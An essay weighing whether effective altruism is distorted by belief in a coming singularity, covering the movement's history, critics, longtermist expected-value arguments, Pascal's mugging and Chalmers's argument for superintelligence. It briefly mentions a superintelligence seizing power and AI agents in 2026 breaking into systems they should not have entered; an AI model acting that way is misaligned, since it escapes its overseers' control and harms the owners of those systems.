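# Is effective altruism distorted by a fixation on the singularity?

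## Effective altruism, the singularity and what critics say

Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reason to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took shape around 2010, at first mostly as a way to choose between charities that help very poor people. The singularity is an older idea that machine intelligence will one day surpass human intelligence and change the world in unpredictable ways. Many effective altruists came to think that something like this may happen, and that making it go well is among the most useful things a person can work on. Critics say that this belief has taken over the movement, that members hold it much like a religious belief, and that it has distorted their judgement about how to help.

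### The movement and its test of a cause

The moral argument behind effective altruism goes back to 1972, when the philosopher Peter Singer wrote about famine in Bangladesh. Nearly anyone who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would wade in, even if it ruined a good suit. Singer argued that people in rich countries are in much the same position towards distant children dying of poverty. His argument gives people a reason to donate but doesn't help them decide where.

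GiveWell, a charity evaluator, began researching where to give in 2007. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, some colleagues in finance had been trying to research charities together, found that good data often did not exist, and paid two of the group, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, to do the job full time. GiveWell found large differences between charities. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, reports that insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria, save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one life.

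The other two founding organisations began in Oxford. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 for people willing to pledge a substantial part of their income. Ord had calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like a student could pay for about 42,000 cures over a career. In the first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million. In February 2011, MacAskill and Ben Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the number of hours in a working life. Later that year the two groups needed a shared legal entity, and seventeen people voted on a name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". They had not intended the name for the public, but it caught on.

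MacAskill's *Effective Altruism* describes effective altruism as a project rather than a set of moral commitments. No cause, including poverty, is part of it by definition. A critic who says the movement has gone wrong therefore has to show that its causes changed for bad reasons, not just that they changed.

What effective altruists do have is a test. They look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, meaning that a great deal is at stake, few others are at work and extra effort would achieve something. The blog essay *Effective Altruism: Importance, Tractability, Neglectedness* explains that this is really an equation, which 80,000 Hours set out:

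good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance here means the good done by solving one per cent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each one per cent rise in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises those resources. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per dollar. If two problems are equally important and tractable, a gift of $1 million does a hundred times as much good in a field that spends $10 million a year as in one that spends $1 billion, because it raises spending by 10 per cent in the first and 0.1 per cent in the second.

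Hardly anyone puts real numbers into the equation, and it has no term for how uncertain those numbers are. Researchers can draw on randomised trials to assess bednets, but they have to rely on arguments and forecasts to assess the dangers of AI. Yet both pass the same test, as do pandemics and factory farming. *Effective altruism in depth* bases its case for AI partly on neglectedness. It says that a few thousand researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to keep furthering human values, while hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of people are making AI more powerful.

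### The singularity, from Good to Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design a better one than people can, its successor could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Good assumed, but did not show, that each improvement would not make the next one too hard. He thought the machine more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. He was also hopeful about it, and the first entry in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* is his remark that human survival depends on building one early.

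Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity". John von Neumann had used it in the 1950s, apparently about technical progress in general. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it only for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which, he argued, existing models of the world would be useless. He thought this intelligence could come from a single computer, a large network that "wakes up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge was gloomier than Good. He listed human extinction among the possible results, thought that nobody could keep such a mind confined for long, and expected competition between countries to defeat any ban. He also accepted that the singularity might not happen if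 the growth in computing power levelled off.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extended long-running exponential trends in computing to predict a singularity in 2045, which he welcomed because he expected people to merge with their machines.

Few funders of work on AI risk still talk this way. Most funders now say "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a weaker idea than the singularity, because AI could transform the economy over decades without an intelligence explosion and without superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Effective altruism in depth* makes the comparison with the industrial revolution and never uses the word "singularity", although it does expect that human-level AI could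 speed up technological progress dramatically. The modern version clearly resembles Good's argument, but a person can accept it and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen.

### How the two ideas met

Oxford was one meeting place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that delays in developing technology prevent an astronomical number of possible future lives, and that safety matters even more than speed because a catastrophe would prevent all of them. Two years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute with a small part of James Martin's gift of over £70 million to the university, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Ord worked there, and according to Longterm Wiki the institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many effective altruists to take up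 AI safety, the technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

The other meeting place was online and in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he starts from Good's paragraph and asks what returns a mind would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. The rationalist community, which grew up around his writings and the site LessWrong, shared with effective altruists a taste for explicit reasoning about evidence, and the two groups have always overlapped heavily. Staff from MIRI, GiveWell and Giving What We Can attended the first effective altruism summit, held over seven days in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013.

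The welcome was not unanimous. Karnofsky reviewed the Singularity Institute in 2012 and rejected a common argument for funding it, that so much was at stake that no other charity could compete, however unlikely the institute was to succeed. But from about 2014, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, put growing sums into reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The funder had grown out of GiveWell's partnership with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

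Effective altruists were interested in AI early on, though the usual story of a charity movement that became something else is partly right. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, writes that the movement began with the moral logic of giving before "morphing into something considerably stranger". Until 2014, GiveWell worked only on global health and development, which saves or improves the lives of poor people now. But the movement's first survey, held that year, only three years after the movement got its name, found that 71 per cent of respondents supported work on global poverty and 54 per cent supported at least one of three causes: the far future, AI risk and existential risk. Respondents could choose as many causes as they liked, so the figures are weak evidence of priorities.

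### The charge and the reply

Critics were making this charge by 2015. That summer Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox who shared the movement's aims, attended the Effective Altruism Global conference on Google's campus in Mountain View and came away worried. He wrote that the movement had been mostly about poverty but was becoming more and more about "computer science research to forestall an artificial intelligence–provoked apocalypse". *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply by several effective altruists, quoted that line. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary in *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), Matthews attributed the change to white men from the technology industry, who dominated the movement and were steering it away from problems like global poverty.

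Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* gives a fuller version of this criticism. I think it is also a stronger one, because it acknowledges that the movement's health work has done good on a vast scale.

Its worry is that donors to AI safety have very little feedback to go on, whereas a charity that hands out bednets can count infections and deaths, and donors can drop it if the results are poor. If AI safety donors also believe that the slightest chance of preventing extinction outweighs every bednet in the world, no malaria trial result could persuade them to move their money back, and fanaticism becomes "practically obligatory". Quillette also cites Karnofsky's 2016 admission that close relationships among people focused on one cause greatly raise the risk that a funder will fail to weigh the evidence reasonably.

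Other critics compare the movement to a religion. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, describes effective altruists and rationalists together as a movement awaiting "the millenarian arrival of a Machine God". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult". Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies, including effective altruism, that they regard as linked. Johnson is less careful than Torres on at least one point, his claim that effective altruists favour protection from asteroids and rogue AI over saving poor people's lives. That is hard to reconcile with GiveWell's estimate that its donors' money has averted or will avert 340,000 deaths. The Trump administration also attacked the movement during 2026, for its own reasons.

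Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defends the movement by pointing to its record: bans on the pesticides that people most often use to kill themselves, the removal of lead from paint, and the final trial of a malaria vaccine. Olvera describes its AI work as mostly dull, covering computer chips, cybersecurity, export controls and records of AI failures. One wing does put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 per cent, but Olvera calls it a loud minority and notes that MacAskill found the arguments of its best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disappointing. Olvera knows the field, but this account is based on acquaintance and conversation, and a survey could overturn it. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, argues instead that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems might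 not do as people wished, and that in 2026 AI agents broke into computer systems they should not have entered. The break-ins support that warning but are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave the most useful reply, conceding in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis in the movement. But he said global health and development has received much more money for many years. Some leaders openly want more attention to AI and justify this by the movement's own principles. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposed turning much of the movement towards preparing for artificial general intelligence, arguing that the work is important and badly neglected.

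### Four claims in one

Critics tend to make the charge in one breath, but it contains four claims:

- Concern with superintelligence dominates the movement.
- The concern is about a remote future.
- People hold it as believers hold a faith.
- It distorts their judgement and what they do.

Any of these could be true while the other three are false. Suppose that AI took most of the movement's money and talent because members had weighed the evidence, expected trouble within five years and were ready to move on if their forecasts failed. Concern with superintelligence would then dominate, but the other three complaints would be false. A public health department is in much the same position during an epidemic. Robinson's answer also shows that a claim that AI "dominates" should specify what it dominates, since AI can be the most discussed cause without receiving the most money.

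Faith describes how people hold a belief, above all whether contrary evidence can change their minds. A handful of members could be certain, whatever the evidence, that an event would happen next year, and still give to malaria charities exactly as before. They might even be right about the event. Distortion can also occur without faith. A few grantmakers whose friends and former colleagues all work on AI could overrate projects about next year's AI systems out of ordinary partiality, even in a movement that spent most of its money on health. And a small group could study dangers a century away with proper doubt and spend no more on them than the evidence warranted, as astronomers who track asteroids do.

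The claim about remoteness has aged worst. "Far-future" was a fair label for much of the argument in 2015, when the case for AI safety leaned heavily on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In 2026, many of the people involved expect transformative AI within years. *Effective altruism in depth* reports that many forecasters expect AI as good as humans at all tasks within a decade, and Vinge's range ends in 2030. If those dates are right, most of the people in danger are alive now, so someone with no interest in distant generations could share the worry. Longtermists still count those generations as well, so the beneficiaries may be remote even if the event is soon.

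Predicting that the singularity will come soon helps defenders of effective altruism answer the criticism that it focuses on the remote future. It also strengthens the comparison with religion, because movements that await the end of the world have often expected it soon. Quillette both objects to plans for preserving human consciousness over millions of years and mocks the idea that "our AI overlords could be arriving any minute". Each complaint may fit some effective altruists, but the first is about whose lives count, and the second is about whether a forecast is sound.

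## Arguments from future lives and from present lives

Whether a donor should pay for AI safety or for malaria nets depends heavily on whose lives the donor counts. Suppose that a gift lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100 million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the gift is worth 80 lives. If future people count too, and there could be 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) of them, it is worth 100 million lives. Both figures are expected values, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Critics mostly attack the larger figure, but effective altruists have used both, and a person can accept the smaller one while finding the larger absurd.

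### The argument from future lives

Bostrom reached the figure of 10¹⁶ in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) from fairly modest assumptions. The Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a billion people live on it at any one time, and each of them lives for a century:

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

When he included interstellar travel and human minds running on computers, his estimate rose to 10⁵². He thought that reducing existential risk should dominate any impartial concern for humanity on either figure.

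In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) turned this into an argument about how to spend money. Strong longtermism holds that the most important moral priority is improving the long-run future, which they count as starting about a century from now. They use spending on bednets as their benchmark. At their figure of $4,000 per life saved, $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives.

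Greaves and MacAskill's case starts with the expected number of future people. This is an average over all the possibilities, and a few huge ones can dominate it. A 50 per cent chance that nobody comes after us only halves the average. But if a forecast of 10 billion people per century for a million years also includes a 1 per cent chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years, the average rises a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ future lives, because they see no good reason to rule out space settlement or conscious computers. For more cautious readers, they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The last figure assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Thornley, in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, reaches 10¹⁴ by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives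 for a billion years with ten billion lives in each century.

A large future matters to a donor only if actions taken today can affect it, and the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some situations, once reached, tend to last. Human extinction would be permanent because humans would not evolve a second time. Rule by a superintelligence could also last, whether it seized power or a dictator handed power to it. It could copy itself indefinitely, so its goals might shape the world for as long as civilisation lasted. Work that makes either outcome less likely would therefore still make a difference in the far future.

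For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a cut in risk of 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Each $100 then cuts the risk by 1 in a trillion. These are their estimates of the expected lives that $100 would save, with nets for comparison:

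| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate of the future population, bed nets are far more cost-effective than asteroid detection and slightly more cost-effective than pandemic work. Only AI safety still does better than nets, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers have tracked most of the big asteroids, and researchers have costed the search for the rest. For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill concede, there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on cost-effectiveness. Their 0.1 per cent figure is cautious compared with expert surveys, but their 1 per cent figure is only their own judgement.

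They answer the complaint that such numbers are arbitrary by working out what a person would have to believe to reach the opposite conclusion. With 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001 per cent chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion removing only 0.001 per cent of that chance, AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets would. They find that combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they grant that the issue is contentious. But a critic who accepts the 10¹⁴ lives and their 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe would still prefer nets if $1 billion seemed likely to remove less than 1/400,000 of that chance. That fraction is very small, but the effect could be zero, or negative if the research backfired.

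Readers can also reject the argument on moral grounds. It fails if well-being counts for less merely because it comes later, even if the yearly discount is modest. It is weaker for anyone who thinks that a person who never exists has lost nothing, since extinction then harms only the people who die in it. Greaves and MacAskill reply to this second objection that AI differs from asteroids. If a superintelligence took over and filled the galaxy with minds, a vast population would exist with or without the takeover, and work done now would affect how well those lives went. The reply holds only if such minds are conscious and matter morally, or if the superintelligence rules over a great many humans.

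The most awkward case Greaves and MacAskill consider is an imaginary longtermist in the Middle Ages. This person might well have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would not have known to support science instead. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act on what they know, and can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. That shows why a longtermist today may be rational. But by the same standard the medieval one may have been rational too, so meeting the standard doesn't assure donors that their money will do good.

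### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

At the 2015 conference at Google, Dylan Matthews heard a blunter version of this argument. When he doubted that anyone could do much about AI risk, people often agreed but said it made no difference. They reasoned that "infinitesimally increasing the odds that 10^52 people in the future exist" saves far more lives than fighting poverty ever could, according to his Vox article, as quoted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021).

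Matthews objected that this logic would justify nearly anything. If a wizard asked for $10 to cast a spell that would save humanity from extinction, he would almost certainly be lying, but with 10⁵² lives at stake, a strict believer in expected value should still pay. Matthews also complained that people were making the probabilities up. This matters because a donation that cuts the risk by 1 in 10⁴⁰ saves a trillion expected lives, while one that cuts it by 1 in 10⁶⁰ saves practically none, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish the two.

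Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies a religious life. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if refused. Bostrom retold the story in 2009 with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he promises Pascal a fabulous reward in return for his wallet. However unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can raise the reward to make up for it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom probably did more than anyone else to draw attention to AI risk, and both told the story as a puzzle about expected value, not as a reason to pay.

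Philosophers call a view fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of a vast enough good above the certainty of a modest one. In *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, Harris describes a donor choosing between two charities to give £1,500 to. One distributes mosquito nets and would very likely save a life with the money. The other hopes to simulate brains so that worthwhile life can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic gives to the second charity if doing so has the higher expected value.

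Most people would buy the nets, but Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that it is surprisingly hard to turn that choice into a general rule. Greaves and MacAskill describe a similar result by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. To illustrate, suppose a donor can fund a charity that is certain to save 1,000 people. Swapping it for a 99 per cent chance of saving a million looks sensible, and so does swapping that for a 98 per cent chance of saving a billion. Each further swap slightly lowers the probability of success and greatly increases the number of lives at stake, but after enough swaps the donor is almost certain to save no one. To avoid this, the donor has to refuse a swap somewhere, and must then hold that at that point no number of lives, however large, makes up for a slight fall in probability. Wilkinson adds that a person who rejects fanaticism may have to let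 events that the choice cannot affect, such as events in ancient Egypt, decide which option is better.

So giving up expected value in extreme cases creates problems, but so does keeping it, as in the wizard example. Philosophers have not settled which is worse. Greaves and MacAskill lean towards keeping it, but they list fanaticism among the weakest points of their case.

Defenders often deny that AI is an extreme case. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 1 in 10. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this is the product of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance that such AI would lead to catastrophe. A risk that large justifies concern without an argument like Pascal's. On this view, the people Matthews met defended a reasonable cause with a bad argument.

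The reply is right about the danger if Ord's figure is anywhere near correct, but it leaves out how much a donation reduces that danger. Donations may barely reduce even a large risk. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, so a person who gives $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance. The same $10,000 would probably save one or two lives if spent on nets.

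Greaves and MacAskill point out that people routinely guard against risks of one in a million. Cyclists wear helmets, for example, and the chance of dying on a 35-mile ride is about that high. By their estimate, a funder who spends $100 million on AI safety has about that chance of preventing a catastrophe. It is therefore hard to call a very large foundation fanatical for funding this work. The charge is easier to make against someone of ordinary means who gives for this reason alone, though people also vote in elections that one vote will almost certainly not decide.

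### Why the danger has to pass

A high estimate of the danger helps answer the charge of fanaticism but creates another problem, because if humanity is likely to destroy itself, there are probably far fewer future lives to save. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) works out the consequences in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* by extending a model that Ord built with Thomas Adamczewski.

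In the simplest version, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives is worth v. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the future as a whole is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that someone removes all of this century's risk. Humanity gets this century for certain and then faces the same prospects as before:

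v + v(1 − r)/r

Making this century perfectly safe adds v, one century's worth of value, whatever the risk per century, r. If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries, and making this one safe raises that to five. If r is 1 per cent, it raises the total from 99 to 100.

Removing a fraction of the risk adds the same fraction of v, so removing a tenth of the risk adds a tenth of a century. But a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is two percentage points, while a tenth of a 1 per cent risk is only a tenth of a point, so each percentage point removed is worth a twentieth as much in the more dangerous world. On these assumptions, stressing how likely catastrophe is weakens the case for preventing it, although people who do this usually think they are strengthening the case.

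The model reduces the largest estimates of future lives. With 10 billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected number of future lives is 40 billion, compared with Bostrom's 10¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill treat 10¹⁴ as very conservative, but even that figure requires humanity to last another 10,000 centuries on average, which implies a constant risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Their own minimum estimate of the risk from AI alone this century is ten times that.

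AI safety may still do more good than nets when the estimate of future lives is reduced, because one century still holds 10 billion lives. If $1 billion removed 1 per cent of this century's risk, it would save 100 million expected lives, or 10 per $100, which is 400 times what nets achieve. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the advantage over nets was 40 trillion to one, and no plausible mistake about the effectiveness of AI research could have reversed it. At 400 to one, evidence of that effectiveness matters again, because a donor who suspects that they have overrated the research a thousandfold should buy nets.

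Defenders can recover the astronomical figures only by assuming what Thorstad calls a time of perils, in which risk is high now but soon falls very low and stays there. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one, removing this century's risk adds 2,000v. Under this assumption, a more dangerous present makes the work more valuable.

Something has to lower the risk and keep it low for thousands of centuries. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, considers whether settling space would do this. A plague or an asteroid that wiped out one planet would leave the others, although a hostile superintelligence could presumably reach them too.

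Many people expect superintelligence itself to end the danger. A well-designed one could spot engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. It could keep doing this indefinitely, for the same reason that a bad one could rule indefinitely. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) describes a feeling among longtermists that the next hundred years will bring either a singularity that ends civilisation or one that "will solve all of our problems".

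This version of the argument thus treats the singularity as both the main threat and the reason to expect safety afterwards. These roles don't contradict each other, but someone who expects AI to transform the economy and doubts that it will ever protect humanity permanently has no obvious reason to think that the risk will fall, and so shouldn't rely on the astronomical numbers. Critics who say that the case for AI safety rests on belief in a singularity are largely right about this version, which requires belief in a good singularity as well as a bad one. Whether AI could improve itself fast enough to bring about either is a separate question.

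### The argument from present lives

Alexander advised leaving the distant future out of the argument when talking to people who are not philosophers. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If AI went wrong on that schedule, it might kill "you and everyone you know", which he thought a better reason to care than the welfare of people in the year 30,000. The journalist Matthew Yglesias similarly argues in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that existential risk seems worth reducing "even without big philosophy ideas".

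Alexander argued that counting future people rarely changes what anyone should do in practice, and he had to contrive an example in which it would. In his example, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only present people. A longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. But nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty, and Alexander included that option only to make the two equal in present lives.

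MacAskill disagreed in a comment under the essay. He accepted that catastrophic risks deserve far more effort even if people care only about the next 20 years. But he worried that people recruited with that argument, if they cared only about the present, might later decide that aligned AI would do so much for them that the risk was worth taking, and push for faster development.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If safe superintelligence would end disease and ageing, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. Someone who counted only present lives should therefore accept up to 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk to avoid that delay. A longtermist should refuse, because 60 million lives are very few compared with 10¹⁶ future lives. So the argument from present lives supports making AI safer, but it supports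 slowing AI down much less reliably. The two arguments also tend to appear together, since members who rate AI safety highly are more likely than others to endorse longtermism.

Shulman and Thornley made the most careful argument from present lives, which they addressed to governments. They think the longtermist argument demands too much, because a government that took it literally would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use for road safety and pollution, is enough to justify spending a great deal on reducing risk.

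They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war gives about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

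Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and estimate that these would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a life at $7 million or more when they assess safety rules, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that sum at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is more than the measures cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to people who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations count for nothing.

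The calculation does not show that AI safety in particular is good value. Only about $10 billion of the spending Shulman and Thornley itemise is for AI, and most of the rest would go on biological threats, including a national network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. The calculation also does not show that a charitable donor should switch from bed nets. Governments in rich countries pay over a thousand times as much to save a life as malaria charities do, so a programme can be good value by a finance ministry's standards but not by GiveWell's. Worldwide, cutting the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives, at $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which lowers the cost to $16,000 per life. Malaria charities still save lives for much less, although the best items in the package may cost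 far less per life than the average.

### What $1 billion would have to achieve

Donors choosing between malaria and AI therefore need to compare AI safety with malaria charities directly. GiveWell (2021), on a page that it last updated in November 2025, puts the cost of saving a life at $5,500 for nets and $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine. Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* gives $5,000 as GiveWell's average for saving a child from malaria. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives, and as a share of everyone alive that is

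200,000 ÷ 8 billion = 0.000025 = 0.0025 percentage points

If $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000, it does at least as much good as the same amount given to the malaria charities, even if only people alive today count.

The bar falls as malaria charities spend more, because they start where the disease is worst and each extra life then costs more to save. GiveWell illustrates this rising cost with an imaginary case in Nigeria, where the first $1 million of nets saves lives at $5,000 each and the next $2 million at $8,000 each. If an extra $1 billion saved lives at $8,000 each, AI safety would need to cut the risk by only about 0.0016 percentage points to match it. But malaria mostly kills small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person alive, so a donor who counts years of life should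 set the bar higher.

Whether AI safety clears it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and what share of that risk $1 billion removes. If the risk is 10 per cent, as Ord thinks, the money has to remove only 1 part in 4,000 of it. At 1 per cent it has to remove 1 part in 400, and at 0.1 per cent, 1 part in 40.

Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures fail the test. A cut of 0.001 percentage points for $1 billion saves 80,000 present lives at $12,500 each, so a donor who ignored future people and took those figures at face value should buy bed nets instead. In his essay, Alexander used a similar conversion, valuing a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse at 7,000 lives. He said that saving that many people through charities of the kind GiveWell recommends would cost about $30 million, and he doubted that longtermists were really asking for so much money to achieve so little.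 By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the same chance would cost $100 million.

But they meant those figures as a lower bound. If $1 billion removes 1 per cent of the risk, as they assume, and the risk is Ord's 10 per cent, the same spending saves 8 million present lives at $125 each, 40 times as many per dollar as malaria charities save. The difference comes entirely from the estimate of how dangerous AI is, so people who agree about ethics and about how much research can achieve can still reasonably disagree about where to give.

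Nobody has measured what share of the risk $1 billion removes, and there is only one world to test it in. Researchers can check whether a technique makes a model behave better, but they have to judge how much that improves humanity's chances. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and saying that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains the claim clearly but adds no evidence for it.

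The next billion dollars may well achieve less than an early billion would have. When Greaves and MacAskill called the field extremely neglected, they knew of only one major foundation focused on it, which was spending under $30 million a year. Donors have probably funded the easiest useful projects since then. AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their products obey instructions, so donors sometimes pay for work that would have happened anyway.

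Safety work can also do harm. A method for making models more obedient, for instance, might make them more useful and so speed up the race to build them. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to consider success no more likely than harm. That is a fair judgement about the field as a whole, but the net benefit must also be large enough to compete with other uses of the money. If $1 billion had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 12,000 chance of causing it, it would save a net 130,000 or so present lives on average, fewer than the 200,000 that the malaria charities could save.

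## Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

People who pay close attention to a coming singularity are fixated on it only if they have poor grounds for expecting one. Critics and defenders often fail to separate the two parts of that expectation, which are that AI will soon match the best human experts and that it will then improve itself so quickly that it leaves people far behind. The first could happen without the second, and in 2026 the evidence for the first is much stronger.

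### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave Good's idea numbered premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is a superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

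1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He also makes every step conditional, so he claims only that superintelligence will come if nothing such as a war, a ban or lack of interest stops the process.

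Chalmers has two main arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers replies that he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that acts like a superintelligence would change the world whether or not it had a mind. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

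The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Copying a brain might not lead to greater intelligence, since a better copy is only a more faithful one. With machine learning, engineers can go further by improving the learning algorithm or training the system for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible now than when Chalmers wrote. An opponent would have to believe that human intelligence happens to be at or near the limit of what anyone can build.

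Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that this might fail if, for example, a 10 per cent gain in one generation made possible a gain of only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then keep increasing but never get more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

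Chalmers thinks the returns are probably better than that. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made an enormous difference to what each could design. This shows that ability can matter a great deal at one step, but an intelligence explosion needs the returns to hold up over many steps in a row, and no human example shows whether they would.

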